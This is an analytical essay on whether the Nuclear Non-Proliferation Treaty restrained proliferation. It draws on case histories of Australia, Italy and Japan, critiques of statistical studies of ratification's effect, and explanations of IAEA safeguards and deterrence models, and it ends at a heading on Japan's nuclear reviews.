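Australian governments approached Britain about a supply of nuclear weapons in 1958 and 1961, and began to study making their own after China's nuclear test in 1964. *Isotopes and Identity* (Hymans 2000) describes two schemes that officials costed under John Gorton, who became prime minister in early 1968. A power reactor programme costing 144 million Australian dollars could produce plutonium for 30 bombs a year, and an enrichment programme costing 184 million could supply uranium for at least ten hydrogen bombs a year. The officials expected either programme to take up to ten years. Gorton then announced plans for a 500-megawatt reactor at Jervis Bay, on the coast of New South Wales. He admitted in 1999 that its possible use for a bomb had been part of the attraction.

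Senior Australian officials argued over the treaty at a meeting in March 1968. James Plimsoll, who ran the external affairs department, wanted to sign to restrain other countries, especially Indonesia, and to stay close to the United States. Philip Baxter, the head of the Atomic Energy Commission, warned of the Chinese threat and said Australia could build a credible deterrent. Gorton's principal secretary objected to foreign inspectors. Walsh reports that when American officials came to Canberra that year to discuss the treaty, they found the Australians very interested in how far they could go towards a weapon without violating it.

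In October 1969 Gorton declared that Australia would not sign unless the treaty changed substantially. Four months later he announced that it would sign. Some journalists suspected American pressure, but Hymans finds that it had little effect, and that Nixon resisted private requests from William McMahon, the external affairs minister, to intervene. Walsh puts more weight on the example of other countries. West Germany had signed in November, and Japan signed sixteen days before Gorton's announcement. Signing before the treaty came into force in March 1970 also had a legal advantage, because an early signatory was not bound until it ratified. Gorton stressed that he had made no decision to ratify.

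McMahon succeeded Gorton in March 1971 and shelved the Jervis Bay reactor, citing its cost and the NPT. He had already been sceptical of the project, and the treaty did not yet bind Australia, but Australia's signature gave him another argument against the reactor. Baxter kept trying, this time for an enrichment plant with French help. The Labor Party won the election of December 1972, and Gough Whitlam's new government ratified the treaty in January 1973, cancelled the reactor for good and removed Baxter from its advisory committees.

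India exploded a nuclear device sixteen months after Australia ratified. China's test had prompted Australian officials to study a bomb of their own, and Walsh notes that India's also unsettled them because they considered India a key regional power. Yet the government did not reopen the question. The Liberals did not reopen it either when they returned to power under Malcolm Fraser in 1975, although some of them had publicly discussed keeping the nuclear option. Walsh therefore sees ratification as "a turning point, a decisive step away from nuclear weapons".

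Hymans attributes the change to new leaders who saw the world differently. Menzies, Holt and Gorton had feared Asian communism, though only Gorton thought Australia could answer it with its own bomb. Labor's leaders no longer shared the fear. Their defence minister said in December 1973 that Australia faced no foreseeable threat for the next fifteen years. They had settled their policy before taking office. In 1971 Labor's William Morrison told an American diplomat that his party opposed a nuclear weapons capability and would join the treaty if it won. The Liberals moved in the same direction, and in 1976 a defence review under Fraser rejected the old preoccupation with China.

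The order of events supports Hymans. Walsh himself says that Labor entered office with a well-developed policy on proliferation, so ratification carried out a decision the party had already made. Ratification might still have constrained Fraser later, since he would have had to break or renounce the commitment to pursue a bomb. But neither historian reports that Fraser wanted one, and if Australian leaders no longer thought they needed a bomb, their restraint after India's test shows little about the treaty's strength.

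### Selection and outside pressure

Italian officials sought a waiver to avoid the treaty's central promise, and Japanese politicians argued for years about the freedom to arm, so the treaty did not only screen for states with nothing to give up. By ratifying, both governments gave up the option of building a bomb, though the records contain no evidence that either had decided to build one.

Australia had the most advanced plans for a bomb. It had estimated the cost of its schemes and invited bids for a reactor, yet it ratified under little outside pressure, after voters elected leaders who did not want the weapons. The suppliers put more pressure on Italy and Japan, where supporters of the bomb were mainly trying to keep the option open. None of the four was a case of the treaty stopping a government that was determined to build a bomb.

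Italy and Japan show that some states joined because others made it harder to stay out. This counts against pure self-selection, but it also makes the treaty's own contribution harder to isolate, because a supplier that can withhold uranium until a customer ratifies could also withhold it until the customer privately promises not to build a bomb. Ratification under pressure was not always enough to end a weapons programme. South Korea continued its programme for more than a year and a half after ratifying, until American threats and poor technical progress led it to stop.

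The treaty arguably made the pressure more effective. It let the United States and Canada make the same demand of every customer, and a customer could meet that demand only by committing publicly. The best example is Italy's failed waiver request, which its partners could refuse because their inspection agreement depended on NPT membership. Without that link, Italy might have got its fuel while keeping its freedom to build a bomb.

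One way to separate the treaty's effect from that of supplier pressure is to look at what a state does once it no longer depends on its suppliers. Italy closed its last nuclear power stations in 1990 and no longer needed fuel for them, and it has not sought a bomb since. But it has remained under the American nuclear umbrella, which would give it a reason for restraint even if it had never ratified the treaty.

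## Statistical estimates of what ratification changed

Italy has not sought a bomb since it ratified the NPT in 1975, but no one can observe what it would have done outside the treaty. Quantitative researchers instead compare many countries. For each country and year, they record whether the country belonged to the NPT, whether it had a nuclear weapons programme, and what else might explain the programme, such as hostile neighbours or an advanced nuclear industry. They then estimate whether members had fewer programmes than non-members that were similar in those other respects.

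The political scientists Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu tallied thirteen quantitative studies that included the treaty, and CSIS reproduces their tally. Six studies found that members were less likely to proliferate, while the other seven found mixed results or no significant relationship. The studies are hardly independent, because they all draw on the same history, in which only 16 states ever launched a nuclear weapons programme by Bleek's count. Much of the disagreement must come from the years the researchers covered, how they dated programmes and which other causes they controlled for.

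### Jo and Gartzke's estimate

Dong-Joon Jo and Erik Gartzke's *Determinants of Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* (2007) uses data from 1939 to 1992 to estimate the effect of NPT membership, holding constant other influences, including a state's latent capability and whether it had a nuclear-armed defender. In their model, joining the treaty lowers the predicted chance that a state has a weapons programme from 10.3 per cent to 8.0 per cent, a reduction of a little over a fifth. They also tested for a system-level effect and found that the share of all states belonging to the treaty had no significant effect on whether states had programmes.

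The treaty did not exist for the first three decades of this period. The American, Soviet, British, French and Chinese programmes all began in those years, so they count as programmes outside the NPT, although none of the five governments had turned down membership. Comparing members with non-members therefore partly means comparing the 1970s and 1980s with the 1940s and 1950s.

The result for the share of states in the treaty is weak evidence too. In any one year the share is the same for every country. It is zero until the treaty exists and then rises over decades when much else changed, such as the number of independent states and the spread of reactor technology. A regression therefore has very little information with which to separate the effects of these trends. Jo and Gartzke's finding is compatible with either no system-level effect or a substantial one that their data could not isolate.

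Holding latent capability constant creates a different problem, because membership may itself raise capability by bringing help with civilian nuclear technology. In *Research*, a summary of his own studies, Kaplow reports work with Robert Brown on the aid projects that the IAEA has run since 1972. States that received help with the nuclear fuel cycle, which includes enriching uranium and separating plutonium, were significantly more likely to seek nuclear weapons. If the treaty led to some of that help, a comparison of equally capable states leaves out one way membership could have encouraged proliferation. The aid study has its own selection problem, since a government that wants a bomb has good reason to ask for help with enrichment.

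### Fuhrmann and Lupu's matched comparison

In *Do Arms Control Treaties Work?*, Fuhrmann and Lupu (2016) tried to account for the fact that governments choose whether to join. They reasoned that a fair comparison needs a measure of what a government wanted before it ratified, and they looked for one in the other treaties it had signed.

The method resembles the one political scientists use to place legislators on a left-right scale from their votes. Kaplow (2015), in *Selective Enforcement and Revealed Preferences in International Security Organizations*, explains the logic with three imaginary states. State A wants a little of some policy, B wants more and C wants the most. If the only treaty on offer is a weak one, all three join and an observer learns almost nothing about how they differ. If there is also a stricter treaty that only B and C accept, and a very strict one that only C accepts,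 the observer can rank them. A state's position on such a scale is its *ideal point*. Fuhrmann and Lupu estimated ideal points from about 280 treaties.

They used the ideal points, with other characteristics, to estimate how likely each country was to ratify the NPT. Next they matched country-years, meaning a given country in a given year. Each pair consisted of a member and a non-member that looked much alike, including in their estimated probability of ratifying. Finally they ran a regression on the matched sample for 1970 to 2000. It was a *logit* model, which in simplified form is:

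ln(p / (1 − p)) = a + b × membership + other variables

Here p is the probability that a state pursues nuclear weapons in a given year, and p / (1 − p) is the odds. Membership is 1 for a treaty member and 0 for a non-member. Membership multiplies the odds by e^b, so if b is negative, members are less likely to pursue weapons.

For a state that faced a threat and had the capacity to build a bomb, the estimated yearly probability of pursuit was 6.65 per cent outside the treaty and 1.14 per cent inside it. The probability of having a weapons programme was 15.00 per cent outside and 1.42 per cent inside. CSIS repeats the pursuit figures without saying that they apply only to threatened, capable states, which makes them look like averages for all countries. Most countries are neither threatened nor capable, and their probabilities would be lower both inside and outside the treaty.

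| Estimate | Outside the treaty | Inside the treaty | Odds inside divided by odds outside |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Jo and Gartzke, having a programme, 1939–1992 | 10.3% | 8.0% | 0.76 |
| Fuhrmann and Lupu, pursuit, 1970–2000 | 6.65% | 1.14% | 0.16 |
| Fuhrmann and Lupu, having a programme, 1970–2000 | 15.00% | 1.42% | 0.08 |

Jo and Gartzke's figures imply that membership cuts the odds of a programme by about a quarter, and Fuhrmann and Lupu's imply that it cuts them by more than nine-tenths. Fuhrmann and Lupu improved on the earlier study by leaving out the years before the treaty and making a serious attempt to correct for selection. But their result also depends heavily on whose record of nuclear programmes is used.

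Fuhrmann and Lupu estimated a coefficient of −1.892 on ratification, which means that ratifying cuts the odds of pursuing the bomb by about 85 per cent (e^−1.892 ≈ 0.15). When they used Jo and Gartzke's record of which states had nuclear programmes and when, the coefficient shrank to −0.943, a cut of about 61 per cent (e^−0.943 ≈ 0.39). For a state with a 6.65 per cent yearly chance of pursuit outside the treaty, the chance inside would be about 1.1 per cent with the first coefficient and 2.7 per cent with the second. Members were less likely to pursue the bomb under both codings, but the estimated risk that remains after ratification more than doubles because scholars interpreted the same archives differently.

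### States that were likelier to ratify

Fuhrmann and Lupu also found that, after controlling for actual membership, states with a higher estimated probability of ratifying were more likely to proliferate. A sceptic would expect the opposite, because if the treaty mainly attracted states with no interest in the bomb, the states most likely to ratify should have been the least likely to proliferate.

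One explanation is that many of the states that ratified, such as Italy and Japan, were tempted to build nuclear weapons and joined under pressure. If so, correcting for selection would increase the treaty's estimated effect.

A second explanation is less favourable to the treaty. A country that did not ratify, despite a high estimated probability of doing so, probably had a reason the data do not contain. An obvious candidate is that its leaders wanted to keep the option of a bomb. A group of such countries would have a high rate of weapons programmes. Matching would pair them with ordinary members and attribute the difference in rates to the treaty.

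Verdier's finding that states in long-running military rivalries were slower to ratify makes the second explanation harder to dismiss, because it suggests that the states with most reason to want a bomb tended to stay out. Both findings can be true, because Verdier looked at a state's security, while Fuhrmann and Lupu's ideal points reflect its record with treaties of many kinds. Most of the 280 treaties used to estimate those ideal points must concern non-nuclear matters, since a data set by Kaplow and three colleagues covering the whole nuclear regime, including arms control and test bans, contains only 43 institutions, treaties and agreements. A government's general readiness to sign treaties is some guide to whether it would sign the NPT, but not a very good guide to whether it wanted a bomb. Sweden, for example, was negotiating disarmament treaties in Geneva in the 1960s while still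 doing research on its own bomb.

### How large a hidden difference would have to be

Fuhrmann and Lupu acknowledge that they could not measure everything that shapes a government's wish for nuclear weapons, so they calculated sensitivity bounds to see how much a missing factor might matter. In a perfectly matched pair, each country is equally likely to be the one that ratified, and a hidden factor would tilt those odds. The bound is how far the odds must tilt before the result could lose statistical significance, assuming, pessimistically, that the hidden factor also predicts almost perfectly which states later pursue weapons.

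The reported bounds are 3.4 and 6.7. Multiplying the odds by 3.4 turns a 50–50 chance within a pair into roughly 77–23, and multiplying them by 6.7 turns it into roughly 87–13. CSIS concludes that a missing factor would have to be quite large to reverse the direction of the findings, and that if bias from missing factors is limited, the findings are "strong statistical evidence" for a large effect.

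Australia's case suggests that factors of this size exist. Its government changed between 1971 and 1973, while its neighbours, industry and alliance with the United States stayed much the same. If the chance of ratifying in a given year was 10 per cent under the Liberals and 80 per cent under Labor, which is a guess, the odds of ratifying rose 36-fold, far beyond either bound. The same election brought in leaders who saw no need for a bomb. A model that included Australia's rivals and reactors but not its leaders' beliefs would therefore attribute the election's effect to ratification. West Germany's signature also followed a change of government.

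The result may still be at least partly real. A hidden factor that mattered in two or three countries would bias the estimate much less than one that affected all the matched pairs, and Italy's government did not change its mind in the same way. But the bound of 3.4 is less reassuring than it sounds, because a single election can have a larger effect than that.

*More Noise Than Signal in Proliferation Studies* (Solingen and Malnight, 2023) argues that decisions to abandon nuclear weapons since the 1970s have gone together with decisions to open the economy to the world. A coalition that wants foreign trade and investment has reason both to drop a bomb programme and to ratify a treaty that reassures its trading partners. Researchers have often measured this openness by the ratio of trade to national income, but that ratio can miss the political decision. Park Chung-hee turned South Korea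 towards the world economy in 1964, when it still traded very little. If the argument is right, many pairs of countries matched on trade, wealth and rivalries could still differ in whether the governing coalition wanted to avoid the bomb and the isolation that came with it.

Governments also hide their intentions, which CSIS takes as a reason to think that missing variables may indeed be biasing the estimate.

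### Few programmes and uncertain dates

In *The Perils of Predicting Proliferation*, Montgomery and Sagan (2009) reviewed the quantitative work that preceded Fuhrmann and Lupu's article. They objected that the start and end dates of nuclear programmes are ambiguous, and that researchers rarely checked whether their findings held under other plausible dates. They also criticised researchers for choosing data sets for convenience, omitting influences such as prestige and bureaucratic power, and using poor proxies for the nonproliferation regime.

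With so few programmes, one date can matter a great deal. Suppose a researcher has 1,000 country-years inside the treaty and 1,000 similar ones outside, and finds that states started twelve programmes, ten outside and two inside. If membership made no difference, each programme would be equally likely to fall on either side, and a split at least this lopsided would happen by chance about 4 per cent of the time. By the usual 5 per cent standard, the researcher has a significant result. Then a historian finds that one of the ten began just after its country ratified, not just before. The split is now nine to three, which would happen by chance about 15 per cent of the time, and the result is no longer significant. (The numbers are invented, but real studies have similarly few programmes.)

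Sweden and South Korea are hard to classify. Sweden counts as a member with a weapons programme under only some of the disputed dates for the programme's end. South Korea started its programme before ratifying the treaty and continued it afterwards. A study that counts only the start of programmes would record South Korea's as a non-member's, while one that counts every year with a programme would include South Korea first as a non-member and then as a member. The choice of method could change the estimated effect of ratification even if historians agreed on every date.

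Country-year data can contain little independent information even when there are many observations. A programme that lasts ten years supplies ten observations but may result from one decision. Programmes in different countries are also connected. Pakistan's was largely a response to India's, so a data set that treats them as two independent programmes outside the NPT counts one rivalry twice.

Mark Bell, a political scientist, tested 31 variables from the proliferation literature in a 2016 article that Solingen and Malnight discuss. He used three techniques:

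- *Extreme bounds analysis* reruns a regression with many different combinations of other variables, to see whether the result for one of them holds up.
- *Cross-validation* fits a model to some of the cases and then checks how well it predicts the rest.
- *Random forests* split the data into groups again and again to find complicated patterns that an ordinary regression would miss.

None of the variables consistently explained or predicted proliferation. The existing models did little better at prediction than an extremely simple one.

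Bell did not conclude that the variables have no effect. Some might work indirectly, and others might measure sound ideas badly. A count of a country's military disputes, for example, is a poor guide to how its leaders perceive danger. Gorton and Whitlam led the same country in the same region but judged the threat very differently. NPT membership could also restrain most states and still predict poorly which ones will seek a bomb, because almost every state had joined by the 1990s.

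Solingen and Malnight accept most of Bell's criticisms but think experts in the field already understood them. They also reject any suggestion that only quantitative work is based on evidence, and argue that close comparison of cases is better at tracing how one thing led to another.

### What counts as membership

Nearly all these studies record membership as a yes or a no, but Kaplow's 2015 paper shows that members vary widely in the verification they have accepted. Kaplow lists seven levels, from no agreement at all to full inspections with extra access for inspectors. A member must bring a safeguards agreement with the IAEA into force within 18 months, but the average delay has been nearly ten years. Only 55 per cent of members had a comprehensive agreement in force in 1995, rising to 87 per cent by 2010.

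A study that codes all members alike mixes states under inspection with states that had only made a promise. If inspections are what restrains states, this would normally make their effect look smaller than it is. The distortion may be modest, because many members without inspection agreements probably had little nuclear material to inspect. Still, the coefficient on membership cannot show whether ratifying worked through inspections, the legal promise or something governments did for new members.

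The non-members are also an unusual group, and their number has shrunk. Argentina joined the treaty in 1995, Brazil in 1998 and Cuba in 2002. The states outside the treaty today are India, Israel, Pakistan, South Sudan and, if its disputed withdrawal counts, North Korea. All of them have nuclear weapons except South Sudan, which became independent in 2011. Researchers can no longer match Japan or Germany with a similar country outside the treaty. The statistical evidence about non-members comes mostly from the 1970s and 1980s, when enough technically capable states were still outside to allow a comparison.

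In *The Changing Face of Nuclear Proliferation* (2024), Kaplow built models on data from one period at a time and tested how well they predicted proliferation in others. He found that the factors behind proliferation had shifted over the nuclear age. The study did not estimate the treaty's effect, but its finding is a reason to doubt that a coefficient from 1970–2000 data describes what ratification does today. It is also a reason not to pool all the years from 1939 to 1992, as Jo and Gartzke did.

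### Starting a programme and giving one up

The outcome in most of these models is whether a state has a programme or begins one. *(Nuclear) Change of Plans* (Mattiacci and Jones, 2016) treats proliferation as reversible. Its *multistate model* estimates separate probabilities for starting a programme and for giving one up, so a variable can affect the two decisions differently.

Mattiacci and Jones found that the nonproliferation regime discourages states without a programme from pursuing and acquiring weapons, but makes states that already have a programme less likely to end it, a result they call counterintuitive. They also found that latency makes pursuit, acquisition and reversal all more likely. It encourages reversal because a state that can easily restart a programme gives up less by ending it.

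The two effects of the regime could cancel out. Suppose that outside the regime 2 per cent of states without a programme start one each year, and 10 per cent of those with one give it up. In the long run, the share of states with a programme is the starting rate divided by the sum of the two rates:

0.02 / (0.02 + 0.10) = 16.7 per cent

Suppose the regime halves both rates:

0.01 / (0.01 + 0.05) = 16.7 per cent

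If treaty members started half as many programmes but each lasted twice as long on average, the number of states with a programme at any given time would stay the same. These figures are invented, and the real effects may be far from equal in size, but they show why knowing that members start fewer programmes is not enough to determine how many programmes exist.

The regime may not prolong programmes, though. Suppose ten governments are half-hearted and ten are determined. Outside the regime, all twenty start a programme, but the half-hearted ones soon lose interest, so half of the programmes end in reversal. Inside it, only the determined ones start, and they never stop, so the reversal rate is zero. A researcher could conclude that the regime makes states keep their programmes going, when it only prevented ten that would have ended anyway. Preventing those ten would still be restraint,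 but less valuable than preventing programmes that would have produced a bomb.

Membership could also plausibly make stopping a weapons programme harder. South Africa could disarm and then join the treaty, and joining helped to end its isolation. A member with a secret programme has already joined, so it can't gain that reward by stopping. If it discloses the programme, it must admit that it broke its word, and it may be punished for past violations. Mattiacci and Jones's headline result does not distinguish this explanation from the one about determined governments.

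### Effects that spill from one state to another

Matching and regression usually assume that one country's membership does not alter what another country does. This is often reasonable in a drug trial, where one patient's treatment rarely affects another patient. But the treaty is meant to reassure its members' neighbours, so assuming that membership does not change their behaviour is close to assuming that the treaty has failed. Solingen and Malnight point out more generally that observations in this field are not truly independent across time or space.

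The problem can be written down exactly. Let Y(d, s) be the chance that a state pursues the bomb, where d is 1 if it belongs to the treaty and 0 if not, and s is the share of other states that belong. What the treaty did to a member is the difference between Y(1, s), its chance of pursuit as things are, and Y(0, 0), its chance in a world where nobody has joined anything. That difference has two parts:

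Y(1, s) − Y(0, 0) = [Y(1, s) − Y(0, s)] + [Y(0, s) − Y(0, 0)]

The first bracket is the effect of the state's own ratification, which a comparison of members with non-members can estimate if selection does not bias the comparison. The second bracket is the part of the system-level effect that comes from other states' membership, and it cancels out when a researcher subtracts one group's outcomes from the other's.

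If each state's membership reassures all the others, the second part is negative and the statistical studies understate what the treaty achieved. Kaplow found evidence of one such influence among members, who were more likely to pursue weapons when others had committed more violations recently. But spillovers could also push outsiders towards the bomb, because a nuclear weapon is worth more to a state whose rivals have all promised not to build one. Suppose that 10 per cent of states would pursue the bomb without a treaty, and that the treaty lowers the rate to 5 per cent among members but raises it to 15 per cent among outsiders. Comparing the two groups would show a gap of 10 percentage points, twice the treaty's real effect on its members.

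One state's decision to join also affects other states' decisions. Kaplow (2022), in *Membership*, argues that American pressure cannot easily explain how the pattern of joining changed over time. He attributes the pattern to how effective the regime appeared, which states judged partly by how many others had joined and how strong its inspections were. A state that ratified in the 1990s therefore differed from one that had stayed out in the 1970s in more than its own preferences, because the regime it joined looked more likely to work. If that also made a bomb seem less necessary, matching the two country-years would attribute to the state's own ratification a change that was partly due to the hundred-odd states already in the treaty.

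### Whether better statistics could settle it

CSIS describes two experiments that would answer the question, though neither can be run. The first would replay history without the NPT and compare the two worlds. The second would assign membership at random and compare members with non-members. CSIS presents the second as a good alternative to the first, but they would measure different things. Random assignment would remove the selection effect, but non-members would still be affected by other states' membership and by members' export rules. Only replaying history would capture the treaty's effect on the system as a whole.

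When researchers can't run an experiment, they sometimes use an *instrumental variable*, which pushes states to ratify but affects whether they seek a bomb in no other way. CSIS hopes that a clever one might turn up. The obvious candidates do not work. Supplier pressure after India's test pushed Italy and Japan to ratify, but a threat to cut off uranium is also a reason not to build a bomb, with or without a treaty. India's test itself does not work either, because it also alarmed some governments. An awkward constitutional procedure for approving treaties is a better candidate, since it can delay ratification for reasons unrelated to the bomb. But a constitution that gives a parliament more control over treaties may also give it more control over a secret weapons budget.

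Angrist and Pischke call a question "fundamentally unidentified" when no available data could separate a cause from the other factors that accompany it. Bressler suspects that the effect of the NPT is such a question, although he regards Fuhrmann and Lupu's estimate as the most credible statistical answer so far. His assessment seems about right for the effect of a state's own ratification, where the evidence points towards less pursuit of nuclear weapons but leaves the size of the reduction very uncertain. The matched comparison does not estimate the system-level effect.

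## Inspection and reassurance among members

Even a perfect estimate of ratification's effect would not explain how ratification produced it. A government that joins the NPT must admit inspectors, who may discover a secret programme. It also learns from inspections elsewhere whether its rivals are keeping the same promise, and if they are, a bomb may seem less necessary.

### From declaration to the Security Council

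Safeguards agreements under the treaty follow a standard text, the IAEA's *The Structure and Content of Agreements Between the Agency and States* (1972), which limits inspectors to verifying that a state does not divert nuclear material to weapons. North Korea joined the treaty in 1985 but did not conclude its agreement until 1992. It then went through every stage of the process in little more than a year.

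A state first declares all its nuclear material and facilities. North Korea declared about 90 grams of separated plutonium, all from a single operation in 1990. Inspectors check such claims by *material accounting*, which resembles a stock audit:

Missing material = opening stock + material received or produced − material shipped out − closing stock

If a plant starts the year with 100 kg of plutonium, produces 40 kg and ships 30 kg, it should have 110 kg left. If inspectors measure 101 kg, 9 kg is missing.

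The agency judges such a gap against a *significant quantity*, roughly the amount of material at which it cannot rule out that a state could make a bomb. The James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *The IAEA’s “Significant Quantity”* gives the current values as 8 kg of plutonium, or highly enriched uranium containing 25 kg of uranium-235. Both figures allow for losses during manufacture.

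According to the Nonproliferation Policy Education Center's *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection*, the agency also aims to detect a diversion in roughly the time a state would need to turn the material into weapon parts if it had already prepared everything else. Inspectors therefore visit during the year as well as checking the annual balance.

Accounting alone works poorly at a large plant. If a plant handles 8,000 kg of plutonium a year and measures it to within 1 per cent, 80 kg, or ten significant quantities, could disappear within the margin of error. Inspectors therefore also install cameras and seals, and take samples for laboratory analysis.

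Samples showed that North Korea's declaration was false. *The Role of Detection in Nuclear Non-Proliferation Regime* (Peh and Park, 2026) describes how their mix of plutonium and americium isotopes revealed that the country had separated plutonium three times between 1989 and 1991. IAEA officials estimated that it had 7 to 14 kg. North Korea refused the agency access to two waste sites that could have settled the matter. In April 1993 the IAEA's Board of Governors, on which member governments sit, found North Korea in non-compliance and referred the case to the UN Security Council. Beyond that, the agency can withdraw technical help, but it cannot impose sanctions or force its way into a building.

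### When the risk of detection deters

Let p be the chance that inspectors or others detect a secret weapons programme, C the cost of exposure to the government, and V the value of the programme to it. The risk of detection deters the government if:

p × C > V

Lee and Nacht (2020), in *Challenges to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty*, include sanctions, political trouble at home and the risk that a rival attacks first in C, the cost of being caught. If V, the value of going ahead, is 100 and C is 300, a 25 per cent chance of detection makes the expected cost 75, which is less than V, so the government goes ahead. A 50 per cent chance raises the expected cost to 150, and the government abstains.

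If exposure brought the same loss, inspections with a 50 per cent chance of detecting a programme would change the decisions only of governments that value one at between 0 and 150. A government with no interest in the bomb would abstain even without inspections, and one that valued a programme at 200 would cheat despite them.

The cost of exposure depends on how other governments react. If q is the chance that they punish a cheat and S is the harm they do, the condition becomes:

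p × q × S > V

With S at 300 and q at 20 per cent, even certain detection carries an expected loss of only 60, so the government still cheats. If nobody ever punishes cheating, the left-hand side is zero however good the inspectors are. Punishment can take the form of formal sanctions, but also of a supplier ending fuel sales or a neighbour starting its own programme. The NPT supplies inspectors but leaves punishment to others, so detection alone cannot explain why a tempted government would abstain.

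The chance of detection also depends on how long a programme takes. If inspectors have a 10 per cent chance of finding it each year, they have a 65 per cent chance over ten years (1 − 0.9¹⁰) but only 19 per cent over two. With C at 300, the expected loss from detection is 195 for the slow programme and 57 for the fast one. The same inspections could therefore deter a beginner but not a state with high latency.

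### What inspectors could not see before 1991

Until 1991 inspectors measured material at declared plants, mainly to check that a state's declaration was correct rather than complete. The agreements also allowed special inspections elsewhere, but the agency rarely tried to use them because they were so politically sensitive. A government therefore ran a real risk of detection if it took plutonium from a declared plant, but much less if it built a secret one. Iraq built secret plants, and other governments learned how far it had got only after the 1991 Gulf War.

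According to CSIS, the IAEA's Board affirmed between 1991 and 1993 that the agency had the right and the duty to look for undeclared material. The Additional Protocol, which the Board approved in 1997, gave inspectors more ways to do this. In a state that accepts the protocol, inspectors can examine every part of the nuclear fuel cycle, including sites with no nuclear material. They can also enter any building on a nuclear site at short notice, visit places where the state makes or imports nuclear equipment, and take environmental samples away from declared sites. Olli Heinonen, a former deputy head of the agency, described the change as a move from accounting to "detective work".

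The Additional Protocol is voluntary. According to the IAEA, 182 states had comprehensive safeguards agreements in force in 2024, and 137 of them also had an Additional Protocol. The agency concluded that all nuclear material was in peaceful use in 75 states. For the others, it could conclude at most that the material they had declared was in peaceful use. The number of states with the broader conclusion was still 75 in June 2026, according to the European Union (2026).

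Some states have a lighter agreement, the *small quantities protocol*, which they can get by telling the IAEA that they have very little nuclear material. Under the original version, inspectors could not check this claim. Kaplow, in *State Compliance and the Track Record of International Institutions*, calls this "an enormous loophole", though he knows of no state that used it to hide a weapons programme. The agency revised the protocol in 2005 to allow inspections.

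States with something to hide have reason to refuse the Additional Protocol, so a clean record among those that accept it is partly a selection effect. Refusal can usefully raise other governments' suspicions, but it does not give inspectors access. Inspectors can also lose access they once had. By June 2026, the IAEA (2026) had gone a year without being able to verify 440 kg of Iran's highly enriched uranium.

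### Intelligence agencies and inspectors

Sceptics object that national intelligence agencies, not inspectors, found much of the important evidence. American intelligence spotted suspicious buildings at Yongbyon, North Korea's main nuclear site, before inspectors arrived, and American satellites later identified the camouflaged waste sites. An Iranian opposition group revealed the plants at Natanz and Arak in 2002. The IAEA largely missed the Syrian reactor that Israel bombed in 2007. If spies and exiles would have found these sites without a treaty, safeguards improved the chance of detection less than their defenders suppose.

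North Korea's case partly answers this objection. Satellites could photograph a waste site, but only physical samples could show when North Korea had separated its plutonium, and inspectors could take those samples because North Korea had joined the treaty. Peh and Park also credit the agency with finding particles of highly enriched uranium in Egypt in 2007–08 and uranium particles at the Syrian site in 2008. The Syrian finding was useful confirmation, but it came after Israel had destroyed the reactor.

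Inspectors can also make it easier for governments to act on what others have discovered. A government with secret intelligence may not want to reveal how it got the information, and other governments may suspect its motives. Peh and Park point out that the Security Council's May 1993 resolution calling on North Korea to comply rested on the IAEA Board's finding, not on American intelligence. CSIS argues that the IAEA earned a reputation for independence by verifying compliance in much of the world. Hans Blix, a former head of the agency, strengthened that reputation before the 2003 invasion of Iraq, when UN inspectors under him found no evidence of the active weapons programmes that the Bush administration alleged.

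In the deterrence condition, neutral confirmation matters mainly because it raises q, the chance that others will punish a cheat. This seems a stronger defence of inspections than a claim that they find most secret programmes. Peh and Park go further and argue that the treaty "worked" in North Korea because it exposed the violation, even though North Korea later built the bomb. Exposure is a fair test of an inspectorate, but it shows that the treaty caused restraint only if it stopped or delayed someone.

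### Whether the others are complying

Inspections are also useful to governments that keep their promise. In 1962 the UN Secretary-General asked states on what terms they would give up the right to nuclear weapons. Most of the 62 that replied said they would do so only if their neighbours did too.

A clean inspection report reassures a neighbour only if inspectors would probably have found a violation. Suppose a government sees a 30 per cent chance that its rival is cheating, and inspectors report nothing. If they would catch a cheat 80 per cent of the time, the chance that the rival is cheating falls to about 8 per cent:

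(0.3 × 0.2) / (0.3 × 0.2 + 0.7) = 0.079

If they would catch a cheat only 10 per cent of the time, it falls to just 28 per cent.

Kaplow builds a theory on this kind of reasoning. Each state will comply as long as it expects enough others to comply, and how much compliance it requires from them depends on how much it wants a bomb and how easily it could build one. States first estimate others' compliance from the treaty's inspection rules, then revise that estimate as violations are discovered or fail to appear. He calls this history the regime's *track record*.

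A few violations could in principle set off many more. Suppose state A will tolerate no violators, B one, C two and D three. If a fifth state cheats, A follows. That makes two violators, so B follows, then C and then D. If B tolerated three instead, the process would stop after A. Two groups of states with nearly the same attitudes can therefore end up with very different numbers of weapons programmes.

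To test the theory, Kaplow used yearly data on treaty members from 1968 to 2010, leaving out the five recognised nuclear-weapon states. He counted a member as violating the treaty in any year when it had a weapons programme. Nine members had one at some point. He measured the track record as the number of violators in a given year minus the number three years earlier. He controlled for wealth, nuclear aid, recent conflict, nuclear rivals, nuclear-armed allies and how democratic a state was.

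In that model, a net increase of one violator over three years multiplies the odds that a member has a programme by about 1.9 (e^0.640). This would raise a 20 per cent chance to about 32 per cent, but it would raise a chance of one in a thousand to only about two in a thousand. The track record therefore matters little for most members. For a high-risk state, Kaplow estimates that going from a slightly improving record to a slightly worsening one adds about 25 percentage points to the probability of a programme. He also found that the record had no significant effect when few members were under full inspection, as the theory predicts, but could have a large effect when at least a quarter of them were.

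To check whether states were responding to a dangerous neighbour rather than to the treaty's record, Kaplow controlled for nuclear rivals and compared members with non-members, since both groups should react to a threat in much the same way. Members were about 10 percentage points less likely than non-members to have a programme when the record was improving, and more than 25 percentage points more likely when it was worsening.

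This comparison is weaker than it looks, because Kaplow does not describe removing a state's own programme from the count of violators. If he left it in, a member that starts a programme raises the count by one, while a non-member that does the same leaves it unchanged. The gap between the two groups could then come partly from how he built the measure.

A better check counts only violations outside a state's own region, which excludes its own programme and those of its neighbours. The effect remained positive and statistically significant, but Kaplow does not give its size. The result also held when he allowed for secrecy, for instance by assuming that states without a nuclear-armed ally would not know about a programme for its first five years. These checks support the direction of the predicted effect more than the size of the main estimates. They also cannot rule out that worldwide changes,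 such as the end of the Cold War, contributed to the result.

The same difficulty affects his finding that members cheat less when more of them accept full inspections, which he takes as new evidence that the treaty constrains states. Taken literally, his coefficient of −43.6 means that each additional percentage point of members under full inspection cuts a state's odds of having a programme by about 35 per cent, and ten points cut them by almost 99 per cent. Inspections are unlikely to be that powerful, and the estimate probably includes some of the effect of other changes in those decades.

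### Japan's reviews of its nuclear option

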